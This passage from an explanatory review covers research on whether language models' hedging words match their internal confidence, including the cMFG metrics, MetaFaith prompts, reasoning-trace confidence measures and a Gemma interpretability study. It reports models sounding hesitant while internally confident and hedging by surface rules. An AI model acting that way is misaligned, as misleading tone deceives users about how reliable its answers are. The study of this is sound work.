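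Suppose all 20 answers agree that Obama is a politician but eight give a different birth year. Intrinsic confidence is then 1 for the first assertion and 0.6 for the second. Next, the judge scores the decisiveness of each assertion from the wording alone. Suppose it gives the flat statement 1 and the hedged one 0.4. For a reply with n assertions, where d is decisiveness and c is intrinsic confidence,

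faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) / n

The gaps in the example are 0 and 0.2, so the reply scores 0.9. Needless hedges and missing hedges both lower the score.

Twenty repeated answers give only a rough estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence. If a model would contradict itself 40% of the time and its wording conveys a confidence of exactly 0.6, chance variation among the 20 answers still lowers its average score to about 0.91.

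*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adapted the count for longer replies, because repeated versions of a long reply may contain different assertions in a different order. A judge checks each assertion against each new reply as a whole, and an unclear case counts as half a contradiction. The paper reports generating the new replies with beam search, which looks for the most probable strings instead of drawing at random. Beam search returns each string only once, so an improbable answer can count as much as a probable one. The share of replies that agree may therefore differ from the chance that the model would give the same answer again.

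### Averaging over levels of confidence

A plain average of these scores can make a model look better at expressing uncertainty than it is. Suppose a model answers every question without hedging. On 90% of the questions, its repeated answers all agree, so its intrinsic confidence is 1 and it scores 1. On the other 10%, they all contradict the first answer, so its intrinsic confidence is 0 and it scores 0. Its average score is 0.9, even though it doesn't hedge on any of the doubtful answers.

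Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and then average those band scores with equal weight. In the example, only the top and bottom bands contain answers. Their averages are 1 and 0, so the cMFG is 0.5.

A model that is always fully decisive also scores 0.5 if its answers fill all ten bands. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe 0.5 more generally as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. But the formula gives higher scores to some strategies that also don't depend on confidence. If a model's decisiveness is always d and its intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2. The table applies this to four wordings, using the probability that a typical reader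 attaches to each hedge.

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Picking a level of decisiveness at random from the whole range would give a cMFG of about 0.67. Every strategy that ignores confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.75 when the answers fill the confidence bands evenly. A cMFG of 0.7 could therefore come from a model whose hedges partly track its certainty, or from one that says "probably" to everything. To tell these two models apart, researchers also need to know whether decisiveness rises and falls with intrinsic confidence from one answer to the next. Similarly, a model can get a perfect ECE while stating the same percentage for every answer.

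### How people read hedges

The decisiveness score stands in for a human reader's judgment, so it is useful only if the judge scores hedges roughly as people do. Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan checked this for one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They compared its scores on 110 sentences for each common phrase with the probabilities that people assigned to those phrases in a survey published by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider in 2023.

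| Phrase | Median reader | Middle half of readers | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.90 |
| "We believe" | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 |
| "About even" | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| "Probably not" | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.33 |
| "Improbable" | 0.10 | 0.05–0.22 | 0.12 |

The averages match closely, but the judge is less reliable on individual sentences. Liu and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 answers and found a correlation of 0.67 between the judge's score for each answer and the survey's average for the hedge. The scoring method from 2024 reached only 0.21 on the same test, although its designers had reported general agreement with the same survey. Newer judges aren't necessarily better. On 800 texts that people had rated for decisiveness, Liu and Cohan found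 that the correlation with those ratings was 0.68 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.55 for the newer GPT-5.

Readers also disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. If a model's intrinsic confidence is 0.65 and it writes "we believe", some readers will take the phrase to mean 0.65 and others 0.85. The faithfulness score uses one average interpretation for all of them. Hedging customs also vary between languages and cultures, and the experiments on hedges described here used English.

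The survey measured how people interpret phrases, not how much they rely on a chatbot that uses them. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Sunnie Kim and co-authors as evidence that hedges in ordinary language can reduce overreliance on a model. A reader's trust may also depend on the reply's length and fluency, which the judge's score isn't designed to measure.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

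In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models from Google and two GPT models from OpenAI on short factual questions. One of the two question sets, PopQA, asks about many obscure people and works. Without special instructions, none of the five models hedged, although even the most confident model's intrinsic confidence averaged only about 0.8 on PopQA. Their cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

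The researchers then told the models to hedge when uncertain. Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose to 0.70, but every other result stayed between 0.51 and 0.59. Adding examples of suitably hedged answers raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. Even in two of the best-scoring cases, decisiveness and intrinsic confidence were only weakly correlated. The models sometimes hedged when they would have repeated the answer, and sometimes didn't hedge when they would have changed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models hedging more in general.

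Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets, including mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best tested prompt for each question set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Four differently worded instructions to express uncertainty worked about equally well overall, though the best one varied by model.

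A model that merely ignores its confidence should not score below 0.5 when its answers fill the bands evenly. A score well below 0.5 therefore means that either decisiveness fell as confidence rose or some bands were nearly empty. With no instruction to hedge, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on a task that asked whether a given answer contained a hallucination. If the models stated their verdicts without hedging, a score of 0 implies that almost none of the repeated verdicts agreed with the first. That would be strange for a question with two possible answers, so the judge may have misread these very short replies.

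#### Prompts that describe the model as self-aware

*MetaFaith* is also the name of a method for improving these scores through the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the prompts. The most successful ones described the model as an agent keenly aware of its own certainty and gave examples of hedges with matching probabilities. To see which part mattered, the researchers also tried prompts with the hedges but no description of self-awareness. The table gives average cMFG on PopQA, with a range where GPT-4o's and Claude's prompts produced different results.

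| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | With example hedges | With example hedges and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The example hedges account for at least half of the improvement in every model, and the description of self-awareness contributes less. Accuracy stayed about the same. Human annotators preferred the new replies to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons, counting only outright wins.

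None of these scores exceeds 0.75, the highest score a model could get by wording every answer as "about even". More frequent hedging could also have raised the scores, so they don't prove that the models matched their hedges to their certainty. The annotators' preference is separate evidence that the replies improved, but people can prefer a cautious reply without knowing whether it reflects the model's certainty.

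#### Other measures of confidence and calibration

The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure intrinsic confidence. For GPT-4o-Mini on PopQA, without a hedging instruction, the cMFG was 0.50 when they used repeated answers, 0.53 when they used the probability of the whole answer string, and 0.31 when they used a percentage stated by the model. For Qwen2.5 7B, switching from repeated answers to string probability lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.13.

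Liu and colleagues chose repeated answers because earlier studies support the method, and rejected the alternatives because these matched the models' wording poorly in preliminary tests. The second reason is awkward because the check is meant to measure how well wording matches certainty. Choosing the measure that best fits the wording will tend to show more sincerity than the other measures would.

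Methods meant to improve calibration did not reliably make the wording more faithful. One such method, Fact-and-Reflection, has a model recall relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. In tests on 16 combinations of model and question set, scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, which corrects confidence with a single number fitted to past results, raised some scores and lowered others.

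Results on the wider benchmark also suggest that faithfulness and calibration are separate properties. For all 16 models, cMFG tended to be higher on the question sets where intrinsic confidence had a worse Brier score, though many of these correlations were weak. A developer who makes a model more modest therefore can't assume it has become more sincere.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and that their expressed uncertainty is therefore only weakly aligned with their intrinsic confidence. They gave no new measurements with this summary, and the detailed results from 2024 and 2025 come from models that developers have since replaced. A model could also score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 while ignoring its confidence, so these scores alone don't show any alignment.

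### Whether a model uses hedges in its own consistent way

All these scores depend on how a human reader would interpret hedges. A model might consistently use "perhaps" where people would say "very likely". It would score poorly, but anyone who learned its vocabulary could still tell from its words how certain it was.

Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 question sets. They told the models to hedge according to their certainty, with at most one hedge per sentence, and used a judge model to find the hedges. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If the sentences with "perhaps" had intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, "perhaps" would have a value of 0.8 for that model and task. They averaged the sentences without a hedge in the same way and ignored any hedge that appeared fewer than ten times.

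They then tested how well these values predict the model's confidence in new sentences. They computed the values on one part of a question set and applied them either to the rest of that set or to a different set. The table gives the average error in each case for five of the models. Spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values within a task, divided by the mean of those values. Rank agreement is the average correlation between the hedges' order in one task and their order in another.

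| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Spread | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

GPT-5's hedges are fairly consistent within a task, with an average error of 11 points. But someone who learned the hedges' values on one kind of question and applied them to another would be off by 26 points on average. Every model had a higher error across tasks than within a task, although the difference was small for Qwen3-32B.

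Task difficulty explains some of the change. For eight of the 13 models, a hedge's value correlated with the model's accuracy on the task at 0.6 or higher, so the same "probably" tended to accompany more consistent answers on easy tasks than on hard ones. A reader could in principle adjust for this, but would need to know how well the model does on that kind of question.

A low error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest error in both columns, but its hedges all have nearly the same value, so predicting its confidence from them is easy and gives a reader little information. Spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models. GPT-5's spread was 0.16, which would mean a standard deviation of about 0.13 if its hedges had a mean value of 0.8. The models' intrinsic confidence generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1 within a task, so it varied far more than their hedges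 did.

Rank agreement measures whether hedges keep their order between tasks, even if their values shift. Most of that agreement comes from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences, so it supports the objection less than it first seems to. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed high for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models whose results they highlight, a reader who moves between tasks can learn something from the presence of a hedge but much less from which hedge the model uses.

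The larger models' hedges formed several distinct but close clusters of confidence within a task, whereas those of smaller models tended to form one dominant cluster. The gaps between a human reading and the model's certainty tended to be largest for the wordings with the highest values. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use such wordings automatically, whatever their certainty.

They also repeated the test on four models with a prompt based on MetaFaith, which told each model that it was highly aware of its own certainty. The spread between hedges fell in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts of this kind raise cMFG, but here the choice of hedge became less informative. This fits the suspicion that part of the gain in cMFG comes from hedging more overall. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompt contained no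 example hedges and the study did not report cMFG for the same replies.

The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the findings may not extend to long reasoning traces, for which researchers have adapted the check. Even if a model used hedging words consistently but with its own meanings, that consistency would be of limited use in practice, because most people who read "perhaps" in a chatbot's reply don't know what the word means for that model.

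### Consistent errors and other causes of variation

Repeated answers measure consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia without hedging, and does so in all 20 repeats, its faithfulness score is a perfect 1. The answer is sincere but immodest, because its stated confidence matches the model's consistency but exceeds its accuracy. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and cite several studies that found factual errors with high intrinsic confidence. They argue that only better knowledge can remove these errors, since there is no uncertainty for hedging to express.

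In the opposite case, a model's answers vary even though it is not uncertain about the facts. If a user asks who won the World Cup without specifying a year or sport, the model might name a different winner each time, all of them correct. A judge could count these answers as contradictions and assign the model low confidence. Yona and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the question from missing knowledge and from uncertainty about how the model is supposed to behave. Each calls for different wording. When the question is ambiguous, "It depends on which tournament you mean" helps a user more than "I'm not sure", but a model can't choose between these replies using a single confidence figure.

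To reduce this problem, the 2024 study excluded ambiguous questions. For one question set, Yona and colleagues relied on earlier work that had identified its unambiguous questions. For PopQA, they used rules of thumb, such as keeping only questions with one listed answer, which they concede may be imperfect. The version of PopQA in *MetaFaith* includes questions about people's occupations. A person can be both a novelist and a poet, so two true answers to such a question may look like a contradiction.

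The check also does not count some honest ways of handling doubt. Researchers leave refusals out of the score, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer when it is unsure. The 2024 study covered only explicit hedges, which excludes replies such as "either the first or the second episode" that convey doubt by listing alternatives, without a hedging word.

Hedges can come from imitation, just as percentages can. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Training on hedged answers could teach such a rule, and it would often produce the right hedge because models tend to answer less consistently about obscure subjects. Researchers could test for it by comparing questions about equally obscure subjects, some that the model answers consistently and some that it doesn't. A model following the rule would hedge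 equally on both groups, whereas a model that drew on its own certainty would hedge more on the questions it answers inconsistently.

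## Three measures of confidence in reasoning models

A reasoning model also expresses confidence or doubt in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer. One step may begin "Wait, that can't be right" and another "So clearly x = 4". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this tone matches the model's confidence at each step. They were concerned that people read a trace as evidence of how carefully the model has deliberated.

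The experiments used seven models and five question sets: competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and short stories that require inference (MuSR). The main results cover two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a distilled model, which means its developer trained it on traces written by a larger model.

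### Why repeating the question fails on long traces

With short answers, researchers can ask the question again and count contradictions. This fails when the model writes dozens of steps. If it solves a geometry problem with coordinates in one run and with similar triangles in the next, the seventh step of the first trace has no counterpart in the second, so a judge can't tell whether the second trace contradicts it. The boundaries between steps are also unclear. Gani and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which a model may place differently each time. A step's certainty also depends on the steps before it. "So x = 4" may be nearly certain given the previous equation but doubtful given only the question.

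They therefore held the earlier steps fixed. To rate step 7, for example, they gave the model the question and its own steps 1 to 6, then had it write ten continuations of up to 200 tokens each. A small judge model checked whether each continuation was consistent with the original step 7. If seven were consistent, the step's confidence was 0.7. To limit computation, they rated at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last. In a test with up to 100 steps per trace, using only 20 of them barely changed the averages.

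The result measures how reproducible a step is once the model has reached it. If step 3 contains a mistake, every continuation inherits it. In one MuSR story, a character moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where someone else would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, gave the wrong answer and received a confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps, answered correctly and received 0.535. The measure can also be too low, because the judge may treat a continuation that takes another valid route as inconsistent, even if the model has no uncertainty about the original step.

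As with repeated answers, chance variation lowers the faithfulness score. With only ten continuations, wording that perfectly matched a confidence of 70% would score about 0.89 on average. Rating more steps doesn't remove this penalty, because it arises within each step. The other two measures don't have this penalty, so comparing the scores directly favors them.

### Two measures built on token probabilities

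The second measure, DeepConf, comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each position in the trace, it takes the k most likely next tokens and computes

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so C is high. Gani and colleagues set k to 5, averaged C over the tokens in a step, divided the average by 8 and capped the result at 1.

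Fu and colleagues designed the measure to rank traces. They had a model answer each question 512 times and chose the final answer by a vote among the most confident traces. On the 2025 AIME problems, keeping the top 10% by confidence near the end of the trace raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% with ordinary voting to 99.9%. On another mathematics competition, the same method lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. This use only requires that better traces tend to get higher scores, so a score of 0.7 need not mean 70% certainty.

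The third measure is the Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), which Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, proposed because a model can sound certain late in a trace that began with a doubtful step. RCC compares the final-layer hidden states of the tokens in one step with those in the next and keeps only the strong links. It then averages the probabilities that the model gave to the linked tokens in the newer step. This average, q, feeds into a running value, p. In the version that Gani and colleagues used,

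pᵢ = 0.4 qᵢ + 0.6 pᵢ₋₁

RCC uses hidden states only to select which token probabilities to include. It involves no trained classifier, although Gani and colleagues call it a representation-based probe. Two of the three measures are therefore different summaries of token probabilities, and RCC is weak evidence of what a trained probe would find.

The running average also creates a mismatch with the wording, which a judge scores one step at a time. Suppose three steps have local confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. RCC gives them 0.9, 0.66 and 0.756, because the first step's high confidence raises the second value and the second step's low confidence lowers the third. Wording that conveyed 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore match the local confidence but score only 0.83 for faithfulness.

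Mao and Venkat evaluated RCC by how well it predicted correct answers, which is the standard for modesty. On Chinese college-entrance mathematics questions, its ECE was 3.6% for one small model, compared with 12.2% for agreement among repeated answers. RCC was poorly calibrated on the harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where it gave QwQ-32B an average confidence of 0.820, but the model answered only 11.2% correctly.

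### Scoring a whole trace

Gani and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to score the decisiveness of each step, then computed the usual faithfulness score for each trace. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short answers with inserted hedges, but at only 0.63 on longer texts. Neither test used reasoning traces, which are full of self-directed questions. One example in the judge's instructions assigns a decisiveness of 0.011 to a pair of questions. A judge that follows this example will score "But what if n is odd?" as extreme doubt, although the model may only be moving on to the next case.

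To combine the traces, Gani and colleagues modified the cMFG score, because a reasoning model's traces may occupy only a few of the ten confidence bands. The new version, cMFG*, sorts the traces by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. It weights each group by the width of the confidence range it covers. For example, suppose half the traces have confidences from 0.5 to 0.7 and an average faithfulness of 0.6, while the other half run from 0.7 to 0.8 and average 0.9. The first group covers twice the range, so it counts twice as much:

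cMFG* = (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.3 = 0.70

This solves the problem of empty bands but makes it easier to get a high score without tracking confidence. If confidence stayed constant within each trace and ranged evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 across traces, a model that always sounded 75% sure would score 0.925. On the original score, with confidence spread over the whole range, a model that always sounded equally sure could score at most 0.75.

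### The results

The cMFG* scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, which Gani and colleagues describe as moderate. A constant tone can also score well, so these scores alone can't show whether the wording follows the model's confidence. The table gives the underlying averages on some of the question sets, for answers given without any instruction to hedge.

| Model and questions | Right | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Repeated steps |
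|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 76.2% | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 65.3% | 0.541 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.806 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded slightly more decisive on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was nearly always wrong, than on LegalBench, where it was right three-quarters of the time. QwQ-32B's tone was also almost the same on two sets with very different accuracy, so a reader could not have told from the tone which set the model was failing.

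Decisiveness is an average over all the steps, and a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer, so the gap between 0.680 and 6.3% is not itself a calibration error. DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces on this test clustered near the limit of about 20,000 tokens. Some probably hit the limit before reaching an answer, which would lower the accuracy.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

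Whether QwQ-32B is sincere on Humanity's Last Exam depends on how its confidence is measured. DeepConf puts its average confidence at 0.607, close to its decisiveness of 0.545. RCC puts it at 0.820, which would mean the model sounds far less certain than it is. Repeated steps give 0.700. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording is slightly too cautious by RCC and DeepConf, but slightly too confident by repeated steps.

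The measures also disagree about individual traces. In one LegalBench question, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier holding. It correctly answered no after expressing uncertainty in its trace, and the judge scored its decisiveness at 0.565. The model's confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by repeated steps. The corresponding faithfulness scores were 0.870, 0.747 and 0.615.

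By RCC, QwQ-32B was more confident on Humanity's Last Exam than on MuSR, but by the other two measures it was less confident. Different scales can't explain this, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't reverse the order. The measures also give different results for which model is more faithful. Averaged over the five question sets, DeepSeek-R1-8B scores higher than QwQ-32B by RCC (0.771 against 0.734) and DeepConf (0.784 against 0.759), but slightly lower by repeated steps (0.660 against 0.674).

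Rank correlations show more directly whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. Across steps, the correlation with decisiveness was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for repeated steps. Across whole traces, it was 0.631 for DeepConf and 0.104 for repeated steps. A trace's decisiveness is therefore informative about the model's confidence as measured by DeepConf, but almost uninformative about confidence as measured by repeated steps.

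DeepConf's advantage may come partly from particular words. Fu and colleagues observed that "wait", "however" and "think again" tend to be low-confidence tokens. These words also make a step sound hesitant to a judge, so a step that contains them may score low on both measures regardless of the model's actual confidence in its claim. Gani and colleagues also attribute the closer match to DeepConf's sensitivity to local, surface-level wording.

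The choice of measure matters less for some purposes, such as ranking models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) ranks models by the quality of reasoning in their most confident traces. Its rankings under a token-probability measure correlated at 0.80 with those under a measure based only on agreement between answers. But judging whether a model is insincere requires the size of the gap between its stated and internal confidence, which a ranking doesn't provide.

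To judge sincerity, a model's stated confidence has to be compared with something its wording claims to report, and a measure doesn't qualify just because it predicts correct answers well. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the length of a trace is about as useful an estimator as the confidence a model states, but nobody would call a model insincere because it sounded sure after a long trace. There may also be no single best predictor. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* compared more than ten methods based on hidden states, using 347,496 traces from six models, and found a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration.

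### What dividing by eight does to the scores

Gani and colleagues chose the divisor 8 after looking at the range of raw DeepConf scores in preliminary experiments. Dividing by 8 puts the scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't turn them into probabilities. Applying the formula to invented cases shows how far the scores can be from probabilities.

| Probabilities of the five most likely tokens | Raw score | Divided by 8, capped at 1 |
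|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99996, four at 0.00001 | 9.21 | 1.00 |
| One at 0.96, four at 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.46 |
| Two at 0.4985, three at 0.001 | 4.42 | 0.55 |
| Five at 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Five at 0.01, as part of a hundred equally likely tokens | 4.61 | 0.58 |

A model that gives its next token a 96% probability gets a lower score than one that is split evenly between two tokens. The model choosing among a hundred equally likely tokens gets the highest score of the last four, because the formula uses only the top five tokens and all of them are improbable. Such spreads may be rare in practice, but the score also can't fall below 0.20, however uncertain the model is. A faithfulness score that subtracts this number from decisiveness compares two different quantities.

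The divisor also affects whether a model is judged overconfident or too cautious. If it had been 10, and few steps had reached the cap, QwQ-32B's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam would have been about 0.49 instead of 0.607. That is below its decisiveness of 0.545, so its wording would have appeared slightly overconfident instead of slightly too cautious. The appropriate divisor also depends on k, the number of candidate tokens. Including less likely tokens raises the raw score, so a divisor chosen for five candidates would not suit the 20 that Fu and colleagues used.

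DeepConf's correlation with decisiveness across steps hardly depends on the divisor, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. The cap does lose information, because it treats all steps with a raw score above 8 as equal. This loss, which Gani and colleagues acknowledge, is most likely to matter on AIME, where DeepSeek-R1-8B's average was 0.909. Comparing models under DeepConf is safer than comparing DeepConf with the other measures, but the results still depend on the divisor when one model's scores are much higher than another's. The finding that faithfulness is "highest under DeepConf" therefore depends partly on the choice of 8 as the divisor.

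### Prompts, reasoning training and distillation

The self-awareness prompts from *MetaFaith* had raised the scores of ordinary models. In reasoning models, Gani and colleagues found that such prompts left average cMFG* almost unchanged under all three measures, so they did not bring the models' tone closer to their confidence. The prompts did change how DeepSeek-R1-8B reasoned and how it sounded. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2% with the self-awareness prompt, and its decisiveness on LegalBench rose from 0.666 to 0.754. In one MuSR story, the prompts led it to notice that a camera lens was in a safe, which it had missed without them.

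To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA.

| Model | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | cMFG* by RCC | cMFG* by DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 0.602 |
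| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 0.682 |

The reasoning versions wrote eight to ten times as much text and sounded far more hesitant, but their internal confidence mostly stayed high. They had apparently learned to write as if deliberating, with self-questioning and corrections, while having little of the internal uncertainty that would justify it. The ordinary Qwen model's high scores aren't strong evidence of sincerity either, since it was almost always confident, both internally and in its wording.

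Part of the drop could come from the judge treating questions as doubt. The comparison also left out the repeated-step measure and covered only small models that had learned by imitating traces. Models that learn to reason through trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, might behave differently. The result also does not contradict *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, which found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. That study compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. A model could express misleading doubt throughout its trace and still give a well-calibrated confidence figure at the end.

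The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was more accurate than the distilled DeepSeek-R1-8B on Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, but less decisive in tone and less confident as measured by DeepConf. Their cMFG* scores on SuperGPQA were still almost identical, at 0.769 and 0.766. A developer therefore can't infer from similar scores that the two models will sound alike to a user.

Gani and colleagues also compared the distilled model with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. Qwen3-8B had very high DeepConf confidence but a much less decisive tone, and scored 0.546 on Humanity's Last Exam. The distilled model scored 0.785 because its tone was more decisive and its token-level confidence was lower. This comparison used only DeepConf. A larger divisor would have lowered Qwen3-8B's measured confidence, narrowing the gap between that confidence and its tone.

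## How one model produces its stated confidence

A model could produce a stated confidence in two ways. It could work out the figure only when asked, using the question and its answer. Or it could evaluate the answer while producing it, store the result in its hidden states, and retrieve it when asked. A stored evaluation would exist whether or not anyone asked about it, so the stated confidence could be a sincere report of it.

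Six researchers at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* by changing a model's hidden states. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model with 27 billion parameters. They disclose that their employer leads Gemma's development. Anyone can download the model and repeat the work, which limits this potential conflict of interest, but the same team ran all the replications in the study.

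### The rating task

Gemma first answered trivia questions and got 77.4% right. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and asked Gemma to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without reasoning or explanation. The prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, so Gemma's next token was the start of its rating. Over 7,858 questions, the ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they were an informative but imperfect guide to correctness.

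The experiments depend on two tokens in this prompt, the newline right after the answer and the colon at the end, with the request for a rating between them. In a model like Gemma, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the states at the newline can contain information about the question and answer but not about the request. If changing those states changes the rating, the rating must use information the model computed before it reached the request. An effect at the colon would fit either explanation, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

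The prompt is not perfectly neutral, however. It begins with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. This doesn't mention confidence, but it could suggest that some judgment of the answer will follow. The experiments show most directly that Gemma evaluates an answer while rereading it. It is reasonable to infer that Gemma also does this while writing an answer in an ordinary conversation, but the researchers did not test that.

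### Changing the state at the newline

#### Steering

In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a hidden state. To make the list, the team averaged the states from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 rated "No chance", and subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the result can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. They then changed the state at one token and one layer:

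new state = old state + α × v

Here v is the difference between the averages, scaled to 3% of the state's usual size, and α is 2 or 5. Adding v at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects at layers 21–25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30–35. As a control, steering at the token immediately after the newline had no effect. One would expect this order if the model formed an evaluation at the newline and passed it to the colon in later layers.

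A large enough change to a hidden state can disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with confidence. The paper describes all its changes as within the range of ordinary variation between prompts, but by its figures, the stronger steering fell slightly outside that range. Such disruption probably doesn't explain the result, because the same treatment moved the control token's states about as far without affecting the rating, and the weaker steering stayed within the range.

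#### Restoring the state after corrupting the answer

The next experiment, called patching, tested whether the newline state could determine a rating by itself. The researchers took 200 answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced the numbers representing each answer token with averages from 100 other prompts. Gemma no longer had access to the answer, and its rating fell to "No chance". The researchers then restored the original state at a single token and layer, leaving the rest of the computation corrupted.

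Restoring the newline state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. If corruption had lowered a rating from 95% to 5%, this recovery would raise it to about 27%. Restoring the colon's state in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes its next token directly from the colon's final state.

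The fall to "No chance" is weak evidence of how well Gemma evaluates answers, because a model could give an unreadable answer the lowest rating and still be unable to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

#### Replacing the state with an average

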